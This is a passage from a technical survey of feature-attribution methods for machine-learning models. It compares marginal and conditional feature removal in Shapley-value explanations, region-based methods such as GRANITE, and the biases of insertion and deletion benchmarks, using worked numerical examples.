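| Marginal | 2, 2, 2.9, 0 | 2.38, 2.38, 2.33, 0 | 4, 4, 3, 0 |
| Conditional | 6.5, 6.5, 6.5, 6.4 | 1.81, 1.81, 1.79, 1.68 | 0.14, 0.14, 0.11, 0 |

With a correlation of 0, all three rows would equal the first.

Marginal removal changes the pure effect of x3 because x3 multiplies x1x2. It draws x1 and x2 together from the data, so their product averages 0.9 instead of 0.

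Conditional removal changes far more. The noise feature x4 gets nearly the same pure effect as the features the model uses, because knowing that x4 is 1 makes values near 1 likely for the rest. At a correlation of 0.5, its pure effect is still 3.5. The full effects shrink for the same reason. At a correlation of 0.9, if we know the other three features are 1, we expect x1 to be about 0.96, so learning its actual value adds little. The full effect of x1 falls from 4 with no correlation to 1 at 0.5 and 0.14 at 0.9.

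The pure effects alone make x4 look as important as x1, and the full effects alone make every feature look unimportant. The Shapley value doesn't resolve this, because it gives x4 almost as much credit as the other features. Only the full effect of x4 is exactly zero in this example. An analyst who wants conditional removal but also needs to know whether the model uses a feature should therefore look at more than one column.

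### Synergy, redundancy and a check on SHAP

The sign of an interaction shows roughly whether it is synergistic or redundant. Enouen and Liu call an interaction synergistic if its ANOVA term rises and falls with the model's output, and redundant if it moves against the output. They measure this with a covariance, which for the two-feature model is −24.28, the same number as in the sensitivity game. By this measure the interaction is redundant, although the formula also contains a synergy, 4x1x2. Enouen and Liu point out this weakness: the covariance combines the two kinds into one number, so they offset each other. The Shapley value mixes both into the scores of single features, where they can't be seen separately.

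As a practical check, they propose training a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, on the same data. If the additive model predicts as well as the original, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy for that dataset. If it does much worse, interactions matter, and SHAP values obscure them.

| Task | Original network | One curve per feature | With some interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
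| Bicycle rentals (normalized error) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Tree cover (accuracy) | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| 200 bird species (accuracy) | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

In the two tabular tasks, adding interactions among a few features closed the gap between the additive version and the original model. For the bird photographs, the additive version treated each image patch separately and performed far worse than the original ResNet-50, even with blocks of three by three patches.

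The check is more useful as a warning than as a guarantee. Enouen and Liu prove that, when features are correlated, some additive models still have interaction effects under conditional removal. One example is x1 + x2, which would pass the check perfectly even though its Shapley values include an interaction of −1.8. They also acknowledge that a failed check is ambiguous, because a better additive model might have closed the gap.

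Their own method, InstaSHAP, trains an additive model so that it yields Shapley values directly. Ordinary training always shows the model complete inputs, so only the total has to be right, and an effect can end up in the wrong term. InstaSHAP hides random features during training and includes a term only if all its features are visible:

$$\text{minimize the average of } \Big(F(x_S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \le k} \phi_T(x_T)\Big)^2$$

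The average is over inputs and over subsets *S* drawn with the Shapley weighting, and *k* is the largest group allowed. The term for x1 must now predict well when x1 is the only visible feature, which pushes it towards the main effect. Dividing each term equally among its features then gives the Shapley values in one pass. In tests on artificial data with ten features, InstaSHAP learned the Shapley values more accurately than FastSHAP, a network that outputs scores without this additive structure. The advantage depends on the model having few large interactions.

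### Why two explanations of the same behavior differ

Herbinger and colleagues turn the two scales into a theory of disagreement. They adapt notation from Enouen and Liu, in which removal is an operator, a rule that turns one function into another. GRANITE has three operators: masking (M) turns the model into predictions for every subset, behavior (B) turns those into a set function, and interaction (I) turns the set function into scores:

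$$a = \mathcal{I}\big(\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{M} f)\big)$$

These are the functions *F*, *u* and *E* of the removal view, limited to the options on the two scales and the three games. The notation makes it easier to subtract one explanation from another and examine the difference.

By their first theorem, if two explanations share the masking and the behavior, the two attributions to feature *i* differ by a weighted sum of the interactions that involve *i*. The weight on each interaction is the difference between its weights in the two summaries. In the two-feature model with marginal removal, the full effect of x1 is 6 and its pure effect is 4.2, and the gap of 1.8 is the interaction.

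Another theorem covers explanations of one prediction that differ only in using conditional or marginal removal. The difference in their scores is itself an attribution, computed from

$$\delta(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[(w - 1)\, f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

where the average uses marginal removal and *w* is the conditional probability of the removed values divided by their marginal probability. Suppose we know only that x2 = 1. The value x1 = 1 has a conditional probability of 0.9 and a marginal probability of 0.5, so *w* is 1.8, and for x1 = 0 it is 0.2. Then δ is 0.5 × 0.8 × 12 = 4.8, because the output for x1 = 0 is zero. That is the gap between 10.8 and 6. If we know only x1, δ is 1.6, and if we know neither or both, it is 0. The Shapley values of these four numbers are −1.6 for x1 and 1.6 for x2, exactly the changes from the marginal scores (5.1 and 1.1) to the conditional ones (3.5 and 2.7).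 If the features are independent, *w* is always 1 and the disagreement disappears.

A third theorem links local and global explanations when features are independent. The squared gap between a feature's full and pure effects on each prediction, averaged over the data and summed over all features, equals the sum of the gaps between full and pure effects in the sensitivity game.

The claim that disagreement comes *solely* from interactions and dependence follows partly from how Herbinger and colleagues define disagreement. They count two explanations as disagreeing only if both describe the same model behavior. This excludes conflicts between a score for the prediction and a score for the loss, which can have opposite signs, and conflicts caused by estimation error. The theorems give an exact formula for the disagreement that remains.

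### Finding regions where explanations agree

If interactions and dependence cause the disagreement, one remedy is to divide the data into regions where both are weak. GRANITE does this with a decision tree. At each step, it tries many splits, recomputes two chosen explanations inside the resulting regions, and keeps the split that leaves the least disagreement. It then uses a penalty on the number of regions to undo splits that reduce disagreement too little.

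The toy model is 3x1x2 + x3 + 2x4, where x2 is either 1 or −1. Over all the data, the pure effect of x1 is zero because the positive and negative cases cancel. Where x2 is 1, the term 3x1x2 becomes 3x1, and the pure and full effects of x1 agree. The average of x4 depends on whether x3 is 1 or −1, so splitting on x3 brings the marginal and conditional scores of x4 together.

Herbinger and colleagues measured the effect on hourly bicycle rentals with ten features, using boosted trees, a neural network and a random forest. They learned the regions on training data and tested them on new data. The table shows how much of the original disagreement remained, as the range of averages across the three models:

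| Explanations compared | One level of splits | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves for individual cases and partial dependence plots | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Permutation importance and pure importance | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
| M plots and partial dependence plots | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
| Conditional and permutation importance | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |

Conditional importance resembles the permutation test but takes replacement values only from rows where the other features are similar. Three levels of splits give at most eight regions, so the large reductions require only a modest number of explanations. Some of the regions are also easy to understand. For example, one split separates working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon.

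The figures of 2–5% may make the method look slightly better than it is. The method estimates conditional removal by sorting the data into bins and averaging within each bin. If a whole region falls inside one bin, the conditional and marginal estimates are identical by construction, even if some dependence remains.

Agreement also changes what the scores explain. If we split the two-feature model on x1, the input (1,1) falls in the region where x1 is always 1 and the average prediction is 11.6. Every method on the grid that draws its replacement values from this region gives x2 a score of 0.4 and x1 a score of 0. The methods agree because the definition of the region, rather than the scores, now accounts for the influence of x1. Users need to see that definition along with the scores, because the scores alone would suggest that the most important feature in the model has no effect.

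GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly, as between working days and weekends. Smooth interactions require many regions. For the model x1x2 with continuous, independent features, each split shrinks the interaction within a region by narrowing the range of one feature, but no finite number of splits removes it. Reducing interactions and dependence together can take many splits, and Herbinger and colleagues treated them separately in their experiments. Memory use grows with the square of the number of data points, so they used samples of 1,000 to 2,000 points to search for regions.

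They partly avoid the problem of smooth effects by keeping interactions between pairs of features in the explanation and removing only those among three or more. For the bicycle data, the tree then split only on whether the day was a working day, and a chart for each type of day showed how hour and temperature interact.

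## Is there one correct way to remove a feature?

Dividing the data into regions makes marginal and conditional removal more similar, but it doesn't settle which is right. Covert and colleagues favor conditional removal because they consider it the only rule that agrees with both the laws of probability and the data. Their critics consider it a mistake because it can credit a feature that the model never uses.

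### The argument from probability

Given an input, a classifier estimates the probability of each class, and a regression model estimates the average outcome. Covert and colleagues propose interpreting *F*(x_S) in the same way, as an estimate of the outcome given only the kept features. The estimates for different subsets must then be consistent with one another, because they all concern the same outcome.

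They call *F* consistent with a distribution *q* over the inputs if its estimates obey two laws:

- **Countable additivity:** the probability that one of several mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities.
- **Bayes rule**, in the form P(A | B) = P(A, B) / P(B).

Two propositions, one for classification and one for regression, then state that a model *f* has exactly one subset extension consistent with *q*:

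$$F(x_S) = \sum_{z} q(z \mid x_S)\, f(x_S, z)$$

The sum runs over the possible values *z* of the hidden features and weights each output by the probability of *z* under *q*, given the kept values. For continuous features, an integral replaces the sum.

The proof for classification splits the event "the outcome is y" by the values that the hidden features could take. Additivity allows us to sum over those values, and Bayes rule turns each term into a product of two known quantities:

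$$q(y \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar S}} q(y, x_{\bar S} \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar S}} \underbrace{q(y \mid x_S, x_{\bar S})}_{\text{the model } f}\; q(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)$$

The model determines the first factor and *q* determines the second, so no choices remain. The rest of the proof shows that hiding features in stages gives the same result as hiding them all at once.

The two-feature model, *f* = 8x1 + 4x1x2, shows what goes wrong without consistency. With conditional removal of x1, the prediction is 10.8 when x2 is 1 and 0.8 when x2 is 0. Each value of x2 occurs half the time, so the predictions average 5.8, which is also the prediction with no features. With marginal removal, the predictions are 6 and 4, which average 5, but the prediction with no features is still 5.8. Someone who read the marginal predictions as expectations would expect 5.8 while knowing that learning x2 would change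 this to 5 on average.

No other distribution over the four inputs would fix this. The predictions of 6 and 4 are correct only if x1 is equally likely to be 1 or 0 whatever x2 is. The prediction of 10 for x1 = 1 then requires x2 to be equally likely to be 1 or 0 as well. Under that distribution, the prediction with no features is 5.

### Consistent with which distribution?

The propositions determine the removal rule only after someone has chosen *q*. Covert and colleagues call the true data distribution the natural choice, and this choice gives conditional removal. Other choices justify other rules:

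| Removal rule | Consistent with |
|---|---|
| Conditional | The data distribution |
| Generative model, surrogate, training with missing values, separate models | The data distribution, if the trained models are optimal |
| Marginal | The data distribution, if the features are independent |
| Product of marginals | A distribution with the same columns, but independent of each other |
| Uniform | A distribution in which each feature is uniform and independent |
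| Zeros or other fixed values | A distribution with all its probability on those values |
| TreeSHAP's tree distribution, extending neighboring pixels | No distribution |
| Blurring, LIME for tables | None, because they are not valid subset functions |

The laws of probability therefore do not rule out QII or the uniform rule. Both give coherent predictions if the features are independent, so the objection to them has to be that the features in the actual data depend on each other.

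Fixed values pass the test only if we interpret it generously. If all the probability is on (0,0), the input (1,1) has probability zero, so Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. We also have to assume that the features are independent, so that learning x1 = 1 leaves x2 at 0.

Consistency makes the predictions for different subsets compatible with each other and with *q*, but it doesn't make them correct, as Covert and colleagues point out. More importantly, the argument depends on reading *F* as an estimate of the outcome. A user who only wants to know how the model's output responds to its inputs has no reason to read *F* that way.

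### Support from psychology

Covert and colleagues also look for guidance in how people imagine alternatives. According to norm theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986, people judge what is normal by recalling or simulating similar cases, holding some facts fixed and varying others. This resembles averaging a model's output over possible values of the removed features. But norm theory doesn't specify a distribution, since people with different experiences have different ideas of what is normal.

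The "downhill rule", a 1982 finding by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, bears on which distribution should supply the removed feature's values. When people mentally undo a bad event, they tend to change something surprising into something more ordinary. If a driver has an accident on an unusual route home, people imagine the usual route. Conditional removal similarly weights each alternative value by how plausible it is given the features that stay fixed.

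The similarity makes conditional removal easier to explain, but it is weak evidence that the method is correct. The downhill rule describes a bias in how people assign blame, and a bias is not usually a standard for judging a calculation. Covert and colleagues also say their review of the psychology is far from comprehensive.

### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Suppose we keep the data from the two-feature model, in which x1 and x2 agree in 90% of cases, but change the model to *f* = 10x1. The model now ignores x2 completely. For the input (1,1), the two rules give:

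| Removal | Keep nothing | Keep x1 | Keep x2 | Keep both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 5 | 10 | 9 | 10 | (3, 2) |
| Marginal | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | (5, 0) |

As with 8x1 earlier, conditional removal credits x2 for its information about x1, here giving it 2 of the 5 points. If the features agreed in every case, each would get 2.5. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use this extreme case in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, where *f* = x1 and x2 is an exact copy of x1. *The Explanation Game* raises the same objection to SHAP's definition.

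The unused feature can get credit without being closely related to the used one across the dataset. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe a model that squares y and ignores x. Nearly all the data is split evenly between (x, y) = (1, 1) and (1, 2), with one rare case at (5, 5). The model predicts 25 for that case, while the average prediction is about 2.5. Because x = 5 occurs only in that case, knowing x = 5 reveals y, and each feature gets half of the gap of 22.5.

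They found the same effect on a dataset of 442 diabetes patients. A linear model used only three of the ten features, but conditional removal gave nonzero scores to the other seven. They warn that a fairness auditor could see a large score for a forbidden feature and wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

Conditional scores also depend on which unused features the analyst lists. If we explain *f* = 10x1 with x1 as the only feature, x1 gets a score of 5. Adding x2 to the list lowers that score to 3, although neither the model nor the prediction has changed. Under marginal removal, x1 gets 5 either way.

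Sundararajan and Najmi also object to how conditional removal is estimated. Suppose we keep only the rows that exactly match the explained row on the remaining features. If each value in the explained row is unique in the data, any single feature identifies the row, so all features get equal scores whatever the model does. Allowing approximate matches avoids this, but the scores then depend on how close a match has to be. This objection is to one way of estimating conditional removal and would not apply to a perfect estimate.

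### Observing a value and setting it

Janzing and colleagues explain the problem with a distinction from research on causality between observing a value and setting it. A low barometer reading is evidence that rain is coming, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain. Conditional removal treats the kept features as observed, so x1 = 1 changes what we expect about x2. They argue that an explanation of a model should treat the kept features as set, which leaves our expectations about x2 unchanged.

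To apply this to a model, they separate the true features of a person or object from the inputs that the computer receives. The two are normally equal, but we can type in any input we like without changing the person. If we set some inputs to the values x_S and let the others vary as they normally do, the average output is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

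where "do" is the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl for setting a variable instead of observing it. The right-hand side is marginal removal. The derivation needs no knowledge of what causes what in the world, because the only causes in question are the inputs to a program. For this reason, many papers call marginal removal "interventional" and conditional removal "observational".

Lundberg and Lee presented marginal removal as a rough substitute for conditional removal. If Janzing and colleagues are right, marginal removal, the default in the SHAP software, is correct, and SHAP's theoretical definition is wrong. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to discourage researchers from "improving" the software with better estimates of the conditional distribution.

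Their experiments add little to this argument. They computed Shapley values for linear models, on simulated data and on movement data from smartphones, and compared them with each feature's coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. The values from marginal removal were much closer to this product. But for a linear model, marginal removal gives exactly this product when there is no sampling error, so the comparison was circular.

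The critics of conditional removal don't agree on a replacement either. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer baseline removal, and object that marginal removal can score two features differently even though the model treats them alike. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each either 1 or 2, and the first is usually 2 while the second is usually 1. For the input (2, 2), marginal removal gives the second feature the higher score. Janzing and colleagues see no problem with this, since the rarer value does more to explain why the output is above average. A baseline of (1, 1) would make the scores equal, but the user would have to justify that baseline.

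### Inputs that never occur

Defenders of conditional removal object in turn that marginal removal also runs the model on combinations of feature values that are rare or impossible in the data, which Fumagalli and colleagues call extrapolation.

The effect can be large. Suppose x1 and x2 always agree, and the model is

$$h(x_1, x_2) = 10x_1 + 1000\,x_2(1 - x_1)$$

The second term is nonzero only at (0,1), which never occurs, so *h* gives the same predictions as 10x1 in every real case. But marginal removal evaluates *h* at (0,1) when it fills in x1, which raises the average prediction for x2 = 1 to 505. For the input (1,1), x1 gets a score of −245 and x2 gets 250. Under conditional removal, each gets 2.5.

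A defender of marginal removal can reply that these scores correctly describe the function. If a faulty sensor or an attacker produced the input (0,1), the model would output 1,000, and an engineer would want to know that. But scores of −245 and 250 would mislead someone who wants to understand the predictions the model actually makes.

If the features x1 and x2 always have the same value, the models 10x1 and 10x2 make identical predictions on every input that can occur. Marginal removal still gives them opposite explanations, (5, 0) and (0, 5), because it depends on which feature each model reads. Conditional removal gives both models (2.5, 2.5), because it depends only on those predictions.

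### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither rule is right in general. Marginal removal is true to the model, and conditional removal is true to the data. Lundberg and Lee co-wrote both this paper and "Explaining by Removing", so the case for conditional removal was never as absolute as the uniqueness propositions might suggest.

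"True to the Model or True to the Data?" illustrates the first purpose, explaining the model, with loans. The paper uses a logistic regression trained on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. Each applicant's features were ranked by Shapley value. Up to ten of them were then replaced with their averages, starting at the top of the ranking. The predicted risk fell far more when the ranking came from marginal removal than when it came from conditional removal.

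This result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score equals the change in log-odds from replacing that feature with its average, which is what the experiment measured. The experiment is still a useful reminder that a score helps someone who plans to edit the model's inputs only if it measures the effect of those edits. An applicant who relies on scores from conditional removal may change a feature that has no effect on the model's output.

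For the second purpose, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, and fitted a Lasso, a type of linear regression that tends to keep one member of a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores. Conditional scores spread credit over the whole group, which is useful to a biologist who is choosing genes for further tests and doesn't care which member the Lasso kept.

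Chen and colleagues also fitted an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Explaining it with marginal removal worked about as well as conditional removal. The elastic net took seconds to tune and fit, while the preparatory calculations for conditional removal took six hours on a laptop. When the goal is to learn about the world, it may therefore be better to change the model than the explanation.

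Giving credit to unused features can also help when checking a model for hidden bias. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference in a survey of 25,535 Americans. They left out body mass index, but conditional removal still gave it credit because it is correlated with features the model used. Conditional removal could likewise give credit to a sensitive attribute, such as race, that developers excluded but the model relies on through a proxy.

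Sundararajan and Najmi consider this same fact a danger to fairness audits, but whether it is one depends on the audit's purpose. In the model *f* = 10x1, a score of 2 for x2 is a false alarm if the audit is meant to check whether the model uses x2, but a correct warning if it is meant to check whether predictions vary with x2. The score doesn't identify which feature acts as the proxy, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple analysis of correlations can also find such proxies. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy" and runs its own fairness audit both ways, on four prediction tasks from US census data.

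### The distribution as a free choice

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) begin with the simplest models they can think of instead of trying to derive the right distribution. These models output 1 inside a box and 0 everywhere else. A box might contain all applicants aged 30 to 40 with incomes between $20,000 and $50,000. The analyst first decides how much credit each feature should get for every box.

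A continuous model can be approximated by many small boxes of different heights. If attributions are linear, the score for the sum of the boxes is the sum of their scores. If attributions also change only slightly when the model changes slightly, the approximation becomes exact as the boxes shrink, and the score of feature *j* is

$$a_j(x, f) = \int f(y)\, d\mu_{j,x}(y)$$

Here μ is a measure, which assigns a possibly negative weight to each region of the input space. Conversely, a classical theorem shows that every attribution with these two properties has this form. Choosing an attribution method therefore amounts to choosing a measure for each feature and input.

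Particular measures give the average prediction with one feature kept, under conditional, product-of-marginals and marginal removal. These averages are not contributions because they still include the prediction with no features. For *f* = 10x1 at (1,1), the marginal version gives x2 a score of 5, the model's average output, even though *f* does not depend on x2.

Shapley values fit the same form, and writing them this way makes the dispute easier to see. With two yes/no features, the integral becomes a weighted sum of the model's four outputs. For the Shapley value of x2 at (1,1), the weights are:

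| Removal | f(1,1) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.275 | −0.075 | 0.025 | −0.225 |
| Marginal | 0.275 | −0.275 | 0.225 | −0.225 |

If a model ignores x2, its first two outputs are equal, and so are its last two. The marginal weights cancel within each pair, so x2 always gets zero. The conditional weights add up to 0.2 for the first pair and −0.2 for the second, which gives x2 its score of 2 when *f* = 10x1. But the marginal weights cancel because (1,0) and (0,1) get about as much weight as the other two inputs, even though each makes up only 5% of cases. When features are this strongly dependent, there is a trade-off between relying on rare inputs and giving credit to a feature the model ignores.

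Taimeskhanov and Garreau require linearity, but they don't require unused features to get zero or scores to add up to the change from a baseline. They consider the three requirements together too restrictive, because they prove that any attribution of a smooth model that meets all three must equal a version of Gradient × Input plus a remainder. Their bound on the remainder grows with the number of features and the model's curvature, though, so the result may restrict very little for a large, strongly curved network.

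They also consider choosing the measure by optimizing an evaluation score, such as the share of a linear model's important features that the attribution finds. The best measure generally depends on the model, and computing the score requires knowing the right answer in advance. Their framework describes the available choices precisely, but a user still needs a reason from outside the framework to prefer one.

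### Questions of fact and questions of purpose

Covert and colleagues concede that conditional removal can make unused features look important, so both sides agree on the mathematics. They suggest an interventional rule for users who want to know how the model calculates its predictions. The two sides still disagree, partly about facts and partly about the purpose of an explanation.

The factual questions concern a particular model and dataset, and an analyst can test them:

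- **Does the choice matter here?** If the features are independent, the two rules give the same scores. Otherwise, computing both shows how far apart they are.
- **Does the model behave strangely on unlikely inputs?** The analyst can run it on the mismatched rows that marginal removal creates and look for extreme outputs. Another check is to train several equally accurate models and see whether their marginal scores differ, as they do for 10x1 and 10x2.
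- **Is the estimate of conditional removal accurate?** Simulated data with a known distribution can answer this, at least for data that resembles the simulation.

No such test can determine what the user wants to know. A bank that must not use a column needs a rule that gives unused columns a score of zero. If the bank must also avoid decisions that track the column indirectly, it needs a rule that detects the connection. To settle this part of the dispute, someone has to state the question before computing the scores, and a regulator or a customer may be better placed to do that than the analyst.

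Some questions call for neither rule. A rejected applicant may ask what would happen if she paid off a debt. Paying it off would also change her savings and perhaps her credit history, so changing only the debt input gives the wrong answer. Comparing her with people who already have no debt doesn't work either, since they may differ from her in other ways. She needs a causal model of her finances, which neither distribution provides. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* argues more broadly that attempts to repair Shapley-based importance add further complexity, including the need for causal reasoning.

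## Can the combinations be compared by a neutral test?

An analyst who can't choose a removal rule by argument could apply several methods to the same predictions, score the explanations and keep the best, but nobody has a list of correct attributions to score them against. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) note in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* that researchers therefore rely on axioms, sanity checks and numerical tests. The most popular numerical tests check one consequence of a good explanation, that the features it ranks highest should affect the model most.

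### Insertion and deletion tests

A deletion test removes features one at a time, from the top of the ranking down, and records the model's output after each step. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly, which leaves a small area under the curve. An insertion test starts with every feature missing and adds them in the same order, so a good ranking makes the output rise quickly and leaves a large area. If the test tracks the loss instead of the prediction, a good ranking gives a large area for deletion and a small one for insertion.

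For the two-feature model at (1,1), with missing features set to zero, ranking x1 first gives a deletion curve of 12, 0, 0 and an insertion curve of 0, 8, 12. Ranking x2 first gives a deletion curve of 12, 8, 0 and an insertion curve of 0, 0, 12. Ranking x1 first scores better on both tests.

Each of these numbers is a prediction from a subset of the features, so the test needs a subset function *F* of its own. Its designer has to choose among the same zeros, averages and surrogates as the designer of an explanation method. The 2018 RISE paper, which introduced the two tests, used a plain color for deletion and a blurred image for insertion. Hama and colleagues explain this choice by noting that an oval patch of real pixels inserted on a gray background might look like a balloon to the model, while a model that copes well with blur might still recognize pixels deleted by blurring.

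How removed features are filled in can determine which ranking scores best, even for a linear model. Suppose the model is 3x1 + x2 and the input is (1, 5), so the output is 8. If removed features are set to zero, removing x2 first lowers the output to 3, while removing x1 first lowers it only to 5, so the best ranking puts x2 first. If removal instead subtracts random noise averaging 0.5 from the feature, removing x1 first lowers the output to 6.5 on average, while removing x2 first lowers it only to 7.5, so the best ranking puts x1 first.

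Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, conclude that for linear models in general, occlusion and Integrated Gradients are optimal when the test uses zeros, and plain gradients are optimal when it uses noise. The second result has a sign error. They add noise between 0 and 1 to each feature, which raises the output if the weight is positive, so reversing the gradient ranking gives the lowest deletion score. Their main point still holds, since the best ranking depends on each weight times its input when the test uses zeros, but on the weights alone when it uses noise.

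### The same 25 methods under three masks

Covert and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2021 on MNIST's handwritten digits. They trained a 14-layer convolutional network and explained its loss with 25 methods, which combined five removal rules with five summaries. They ran insertion and deletion tests on 100 digits with three ways of masking pixels: zeros, a surrogate model, and a new classifier trained on images with missing pixels. The table shows the average deletion scores of the five methods that use the Shapley value. Higher scores are better because the test tracks the loss.

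| Removal rule in the explanation | Test masks with zeros | Test masks with the surrogate | Test uses a model trained on missing inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default values (zeros) | 10.286 | 0.466 | 0.690 |
| Uniform | 5.003 | 0.720 | 0.833 |
| Product of marginals | 5.611 | 0.888 | 1.060 |
| Marginal | 6.797 | 1.451 | 1.781 |
| Surrogate | 4.443 | 3.151 | 3.728 |

When the mask changes from zeros to the surrogate, default values drop from first place to last and the surrogate rises from last to first. The other three methods keep the same order. The reversal happens because a method that scores pixels by what happens when they become zero has an advantage in a test that sets them to zero.

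The insertion scores, where lower is better, are less clear-cut. With zeros as the mask, default values are the matching method, but their score of 0.134 is no real advantage over marginal removal at 0.125. Both do much better than the surrogate at 0.347. With the surrogate as the mask, the surrogate method scores 0.014 and default values 0.100.

Covert and colleagues don't consider the third mask neutral either, even though none of the 25 methods uses its classifier. Like the surrogate, a classifier trained on missing inputs approximates conditional removal, which explains why the last two columns of the table are so similar. The third test also measures how much information the pixels carry about the digit, not how the original network uses them.

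Other common tests have similar biases. Sensitivity-n compares the sum of the scores for a group of features with the drop in the prediction when those features are set to zero, which favors methods that also remove features by setting them to zero. ROAR retrains the model after removing features, which favors methods that take retraining into account. Sarpong and Commey point out that some researchers measure faithfulness by whether the scores add up to the change in the prediction. Any method that satisfies the efficiency axiom passes that test automatically.

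Some of the differences in the MNIST experiment may also come from estimation error. When both the explanation and the mask use zeros, the mean when included gets a deletion score of 9.508 and the Banzhaf value gets 5.636. These two summaries would rank the features identically if computed exactly over equally likely subsets, and the test uses only the ranking. Unless the experiment drew subsets differently for the two, the gap must reflect sampling error, so smaller gaps between methods could have the same cause.

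### Why Shapley values do well

The choice of summary also affects the results. When both the explanation and the test use the surrogate to remove features, the deletion score is 3.151 for the Shapley value but only 0.426 for removing one feature at a time. Covert and colleagues attribute the Shapley value's success to the design of the test. An insertion or deletion curve includes one subset of each size and weights all sizes equally, as the Shapley value does. Summaries that depend on a single subset size can still do better. In the insertion test with the third mask, including one feature at a time scored 0.011 with the surrogate, slightly better than the Shapley value's 0.015.

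Hama and colleagues prove that ranking features by Shapley value gives the best possible curve for additive models and for increasing functions of them, such as logistic regression. Interactions can break this result. Suppose a model outputs 10 if at least one of two features is on, plus 6 if a third is on, and all three are on in the input. The third feature has a Shapley value of 6 and the other two have 5 each. Inserting features in Shapley order gives outputs of 6, 16 and 16, but starting with one of the pair can give 10, 16 and 16. For deletion, the Shapley order is best, giving 10, 10 and 0, while starting with one of the pair gives at best 16, 6 and 0. The best ranking can therefore differ between insertion and deletion, even with the same mask.

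### Separating the test from the mask

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* also reports that different tests based on changing pixels, also called pixel flipping, rank methods differently. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much the rankings vary and proposed a remedy. They built 40 versions of the test from five fillers, four patch counts and two differently trained ResNet-50 networks, then used each to rank six attribution methods and a random ranking on 100 photographs. The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings of the methods when the most important patches were removed first, and 23 when the least important were removed first. Someone promoting a particular method could therefore pick a version in which it ranked first.

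They traced much of the disagreement to how quickly the prediction collapses when patches disappear in random order. If it collapses at once, a good ranking can hardly make it fall faster, so removing the most important patches first reveals little. If the prediction barely changes, removing the least important first reveals little. Their symmetric relevance gain (SRG) combines the two:

$$\text{SRG} = \text{area (least important first)} - \text{area (most important first)}$$

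A random ranking scores zero on average regardless of which filler is used, because its two areas cancel. With SRG, the 40 versions produced only 7 different rankings of the methods, and these differed mainly in the order of neighboring or low-ranked methods.

The six methods in this comparison all use gradients or propagation, so the result doesn't show whether SRG is fair to methods that differ in their removal rules. To address this, Blücher and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which they computed Shapley values with four fillers and tested each version with the same four. When the test filled patches with the average color, Shapley values based on the average color ranked first and those based on inpainting (continuing the surrounding pixels into the gap) ranked last. When the test used inpainting, this order reversed, as it had for default values and the surrogate on MNIST.

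The mismatch was much less damaging here, though. In the inpainting test, matched Shapley values scored 0.47 and the worst mismatched version scored 0.40. The best alternative, layer-wise relevance propagation, scored 0.35. So the test could be used to distinguish Shapley values from the other methods it included, but not to decide which filler the Shapley values should use.

SRG also favors one summary. With three features ranked 1, 2, 3, we can rearrange the areas (here simple sums of outputs) to get

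$$\text{SRG} = 2(a_1 - a_3)$$

where a₁ and a₃ are the Shapley values of the first and last features, computed with the test's own removal rule. The score is highest when the feature with the largest Shapley value comes first and the one with the smallest comes last. In the example with outputs of 10 and 6, the Shapley order scores 2 and an order that starts with one of the pair scores at most 0. The formula is exact only for two or three features (with two, the factor is 1 instead of 2), but it shows that removing a test's dependence on the filler doesn't make it neutral between summaries.

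Picard and colleagues dispute that SRG removes the dependence on the filler. They computed it with 10 fillers and 12 attribution methods, using 14,000 explanations of a ResNet-50, and found it as unstable as the two original tests. They suspect that SRG looked stable in the earlier study because that study used no fillers that remove information thoroughly.

They also found a reason to be wary of stable rankings in general. Insertion rankings changed much less with the filler than deletion rankings did, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike those the network had trained on. The stability might therefore reflect how the network handles strange images. They propose designing a filler for each network, an image that brings the activity feeding its final layer as close to zero as possible. This removes more information than the other fillers they tried and produces less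 unusual inputs. But it is still a removal rule, and an explanation method that used the same filler would presumably do well in the test.

### Training an explanation to pass the test

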